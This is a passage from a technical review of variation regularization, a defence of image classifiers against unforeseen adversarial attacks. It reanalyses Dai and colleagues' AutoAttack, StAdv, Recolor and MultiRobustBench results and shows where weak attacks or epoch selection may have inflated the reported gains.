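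In 2022 Dai and colleagues ran all four AutoAttack components on two ResNet-18s trained with variation regularization on CIFAR-10. APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy, APGD-T targets specific wrong classes, and FAB-T searches for the nearest decision boundary. Square changes random square patches and uses no gradients, which makes it the most direct check for gradient masking.

| Source | Attack tested | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
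|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, λ = 0.5 | Source | 51.56% | 48.84% | 48.84% | 48.84% |
| ℓ∞, λ = 0.5 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | 37.84% | 33.72% | 33.69% | 33.69% |
| ℓ∞, λ = 0.5 | ℓ2, radius 1 | 30.56% | 24.93% | 24.38% | 24.38% |
| ℓ2, λ = 1 | Source | 68.00% | 67.39% | 67.38% | 67.38% |
| ℓ2, λ = 1 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | 18.23% | 14.73% | 13.43% | 13.43% |
| ℓ2, λ = 1 | ℓ2, radius 1 | 44.16% | 41.67% | 40.74% | 40.74% |

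Dai and colleagues read these figures as consistent across attacks and concluded that VR does not mask gradients. But the figures look like running totals, since they never rise from left to right and the last two columns agree exactly in all six rows. If so, 48.84% is the accuracy left after all four attacks, not Square's own result, and Square found no errors that the three gradient attacks had missed. This is still evidence against masking, because if VR masked gradients, Square should have found such errors. It is not conclusive, since Square is a random search and can miss errors too.

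The first column also shows how comparing accuracies under different attacks can suggest a false gain. At ℓ2 radius 1, the penalized ℓ∞-trained network has 30.56% accuracy under APGD-CE alone, almost six points above the unpenalized network's 24.94% under full AutoAttack. Under full AutoAttack, the penalized network has 24.38%, slightly less than the unpenalized one.

For ℓp attacks, the worry is largely answered. A network trained with VR is also easy to test with AutoAttack, because it has no random steps or preprocessing and its gradients are available, so the usual reasons for AutoAttack to fail are absent. However, AutoAttack covers only ℓp balls, so it doesn't check the largest gain in the main results, which is 33.64 points on StAdv.

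An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs for a particular defence. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, invites evaluations with adaptive attacks, but Dai and colleagues report none against VR. For StAdv, a reasonable attempt would use many random starts and up to 1,000 steps, and stop only when accuracy no longer falls. It would also try images that fooled the unpenalized network. If those succeed where a direct attack fails, the direct attack is missing errors. Finally, it would raise the StAdv bound until photographs become unrecognizable. If accuracy is still well above guessing at that point, the attack is failing to find images that fool the network.

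### Two tests of the same networks disagree

The 2022 paper contains an accidental second test of StAdv and Recolor. For a comparison with joint training, Dai and colleagues measured the same penalized networks again under each target attack alone. Withstanding the target attack alone is easier than withstanding both it and the source attack, so accuracy should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell for several networks.

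| Network with VR | StAdv and source | StAdv alone | Recolor and source | Recolor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 34.40% | 32.15% | 67.30% | 60.07% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 18.62% | 16.09% | 48.84% | 47.38% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 18.04% | 16.25% | 75.26% | 44.99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 5.12% | 4.17% | 36.96% | 18.98% |

Identical attacks could not produce this result. The clean accuracies match, so the networks appear to be the same, and the second set of attacks must have been stronger. On ImageNette, the first Recolor test missed at least 30% of the test images that the second one broke.

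A stronger Recolor attack in the one-step and three-step tests would also explain why, in the earlier comparison of training steps, the unpenalized network had nearly twice the Recolor accuracy after ten-step training as after one-step or three-step training. The ten-step figure, 66.52%, is the one in the main results, so the difference may come from the test rather than the training. In that case, the fairest Recolor comparison for an ℓ2 source is between the two one-step networks, and the weak attack hid a gain of about 31 points. The 2025 experiments also found a gain under Recolor with the same source, though a smaller one of about 15 points.

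Union accuracy changed less, falling by 0.5 to 2.0 points in the second test for all eight networks. The unpenalized networks were not retested, but a stronger attack could only have lowered their accuracy. Subtracting their original union accuracy from the penalized networks' second result therefore gives a cautious estimate of each gain. The estimate is 10.9 points for the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 for the WideResNet, but only 1.0 for VGG-16 and 0.2 for the ℓ∞-trained network on CIFAR-100. The first two gains are too large for this problem to explain, but the last has almost disappeared.

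StAdv figures from 2025 also vary with the test. The ℓ∞-trained network with ALR whose two StAdv results differed gained 20 points over the unpenalized network in one test and 13 in the other.

### Attacks outside the main results

A gain that appears across unrelated attacks is less likely to be an accident, because masking that defeats one attack's search may not defeat another's. Dai and colleagues tested the two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s on attacks used in neither training nor the main results. The JPEG attacks alter the numbers that JPEG compression stores, and the elastic attack warps the image. Each figure again includes the source attack.

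| Attack and bound | ℓ2 source, λ = 0 → 1 | ℓ∞ source, λ = 0 → 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, 0.007 | 45.80 → 48.32% | 26.03 → 29.50% |
| Wasserstein, 0.01 | 31.75 → 47.58% | 16.62 → 20.89% |
| ℓ∞ JPEG, 0.125 | 48.73 → 56.99% | 34.45 → 36.63% |
| ℓ1 JPEG, 64 | 6.42 → 21.75% | 2.32 → 7.25% |
| Elastic, 0.25 | 13.49 → 25.67% | 25.23 → 29.62% |
| PPGD, 0.5 | 3.65 → 24.21% | 2.44 → 4.96% |
| LPA, 0.5 | 0.49 → 4.12% | 0.28 → 2.18% |

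All 14 accuracies rise, which is good evidence that VR does more than defeat one kind of search. The sizes of the gains are less certain. PPGD and LPA search the same LPIPS ball of radius 0.5, but the ℓ2-trained network gains 20.56 points under PPGD and only 3.63 under the stronger LPA. Testing with PPGD alone would therefore have given a gain more than five times as large. The network's true accuracy on that ball is at most 4.12%, so for most of the images that survive PPGD, the ball contains adversarial examples that PPGD missed.

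The Wasserstein results for the penalized ℓ2-trained network also look odd. When the bound increases from 0.007 to 0.01, the unpenalized network loses 14 points and the penalized one loses less than a point, although the penalized one had already lost 19 points relative to the source at 0.007. Its losses may really level off there, or the attack may have stopped making progress. A longer run at a few larger bounds would distinguish the two explanations.

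### Seeds and checkpoints

For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, the gains in union accuracy are far larger than the variation over three training runs reported above. The result for the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-100 network comes from a single run, and its gain of only 1.06 points could plausibly disappear with a second seed.

Choosing when to stop training introduces another error. In 2022, Dai and colleagues chose each AT-VR network's epoch by its robust accuracy on the same test images they used for the final results. An accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If 20 epochs were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.9 points too high on average. The actual bias is smaller because the epochs share the same test images and have similar weights. It also raises the scores of both the penalized and unpenalized networks, so it affects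 the difference between them even less.

A bias of this size cannot produce an 11-point gain in union accuracy, but it is comparable to the gains in source accuracy, which are at most 2.3 points. The paper also does not specify which attack was used to choose the best epoch for the ℓp sources. Choosing it with the source attack would use no information about the targets, but choosing it with the union of all attacks would mean the targets were no longer unseen.

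The choice of epoch can also affect which attacks a network resists. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, found that with more epochs of perceptual adversarial training, average robustness over many attacks rose, but robustness to the worst attack fell because of elastic attacks. A defender who keeps the epoch with the best source accuracy may therefore keep one that is weak against another attack. Choosing the epoch on the same validation images used to choose λ avoids the selection bias.

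### Training on every target attack

A real gain may still be small compared with the gains from other defenses. Dai and colleagues compared VR on all three data sets with the joint training described earlier. The union accuracy in this table comes from the second, stronger test.

| Data set and network | All attacks: clean | All attacks: union | VR source | VR: clean | VR: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
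| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.81% | 27.23% | ℓ2 | 85.21% | 11.27% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.81% | 27.23% | ℓ∞ | 72.91% | 10.58% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 80.98% | 4.98% | ℓ∞ | 72.73% | 13.26% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 67.26% | 26.12% | ℓ∞ | 77.80% | 5.38% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 69.32% | 37.25% | ℓ2 | 85.22% | 5.83% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 69.32% | 37.25% | ℓ∞ | 78.01% | 31.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 52.06% | 5.04% | ℓ2 | 51.53% | 2.26% |
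| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 52.06% | 5.04% | ℓ∞ | 48.97% | 2.59% |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, joint training has more than twice the union accuracy of VR, and higher clean accuracy than VR with the ℓ∞ source. On ImageNette with an ℓ∞ source, VR reaches 83% of joint training's union accuracy, and its clean accuracy is almost 9 points higher. Dai and colleagues treat joint training as an upper bound on what VR could achieve, because joint training uses attacks that VR isn't trained on.

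The WideResNet does not follow this pattern. Joint training left it with 9.83% accuracy under StAdv, an attack it had trained on. Dai and colleagues suspect the cause was shorter training, 100 epochs instead of 200. The jointly trained networks were also measured at their last epoch, while the VR networks were measured at their best. Yet the ResNet-18 and VGG-16 were also jointly trained for 100 epochs and measured at the last one, and both exceeded 26%. In 2025, joint training of a WideResNet reached 37.44% on a union of four attacks with smaller ℓp radii. The 4.98% therefore looks more like the result of a failed run than a limit of joint training, so it is poor evidence that VR can beat joint training.

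The gap between the two approaches also depends on the test. On the same 2025 union, a WideResNet trained with ALR and an ℓ2 source reached 31.27%, only about 6 points behind.

### Tests by other groups

*MultiRobustBench* is the broadest test that includes VR. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). All three of the 2022 paper's authors also co-wrote *MultiRobustBench*, so it is not an independent check.

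Attacks differ in difficulty, so the benchmark compares each accuracy with what a specialist can achieve. For a model h and an attack P, it computes

100 · acc(h, P) / acc*(P),

where acc*(P) is the average accuracy of three ResNet-18s adversarially trained on P itself. The average of this ratio over all attacks gives one ranking, and its minimum gives another. Suppose specialists have 50% accuracy against each of two attacks, and a model has 40% against one and 2% against the other. Its ratios are 80 and 4, so its average score is 42 and its worst-case score is 4.

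PAT with VR came first in the worst-case ranking with a score of 3.30, followed by PAT without VR at 3.04 and Jin and Rinard's manifold regularization at 2.47. The 0.26 lead over plain PAT is tiny. If the specialist's accuracy on the worst attack is 50%, it equals 0.13 percentage points, or 13 images in 10,000. First place also means little here, because the constant classifier discussed earlier, which is 10% accurate under any attack, would score at least 10 and beat all 16 defences. Dai and colleagues likewise note that every defence does worse than random guessing in the worst case.

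The benchmark also includes a stability constant, the steepest change in accuracy between a training attack and a test attack of nearly equal difficulty. Lower values are better. The constant was 5,823 for PAT alone and 4,947 for PAT with VR, but 1.75 for manifold regularization, so PAT was still far from stable with VR.

The perceptual models rank lower by average score. A WideResNet trained with TRADES on only ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, with a million synthetic images added, came second with 65.44. Its clean accuracy was 91.79%, compared with 72.47% for PAT with VR. In a separate experiment, adding a million synthetic images to PAT raised the average score of a ResNet-18 but hardly changed its worst-case score. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. A comparison of VR with another defence therefore needs to use the same network and training data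 for both, or it will partly measure the effect of differences in them.

In 2025 Dai and colleagues used VR as a baseline for ALR and confirmed the direction of the 2022 gains, with a larger network and a search that needed less compute. Dai and Mittal worked on both papers. Other groups working on the same problem have tended to use different baselines. In 2026 Hou and Liu compared their method with TRADES, MART, NuAT, MoRE and ensembles, but not with VR. Xie and colleagues review defences, including PAT, against several kinds of attack, but do not discuss VR. The 2022 code is public, so an outside group could begin by rerunning StAdv on the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 with a much longer search.
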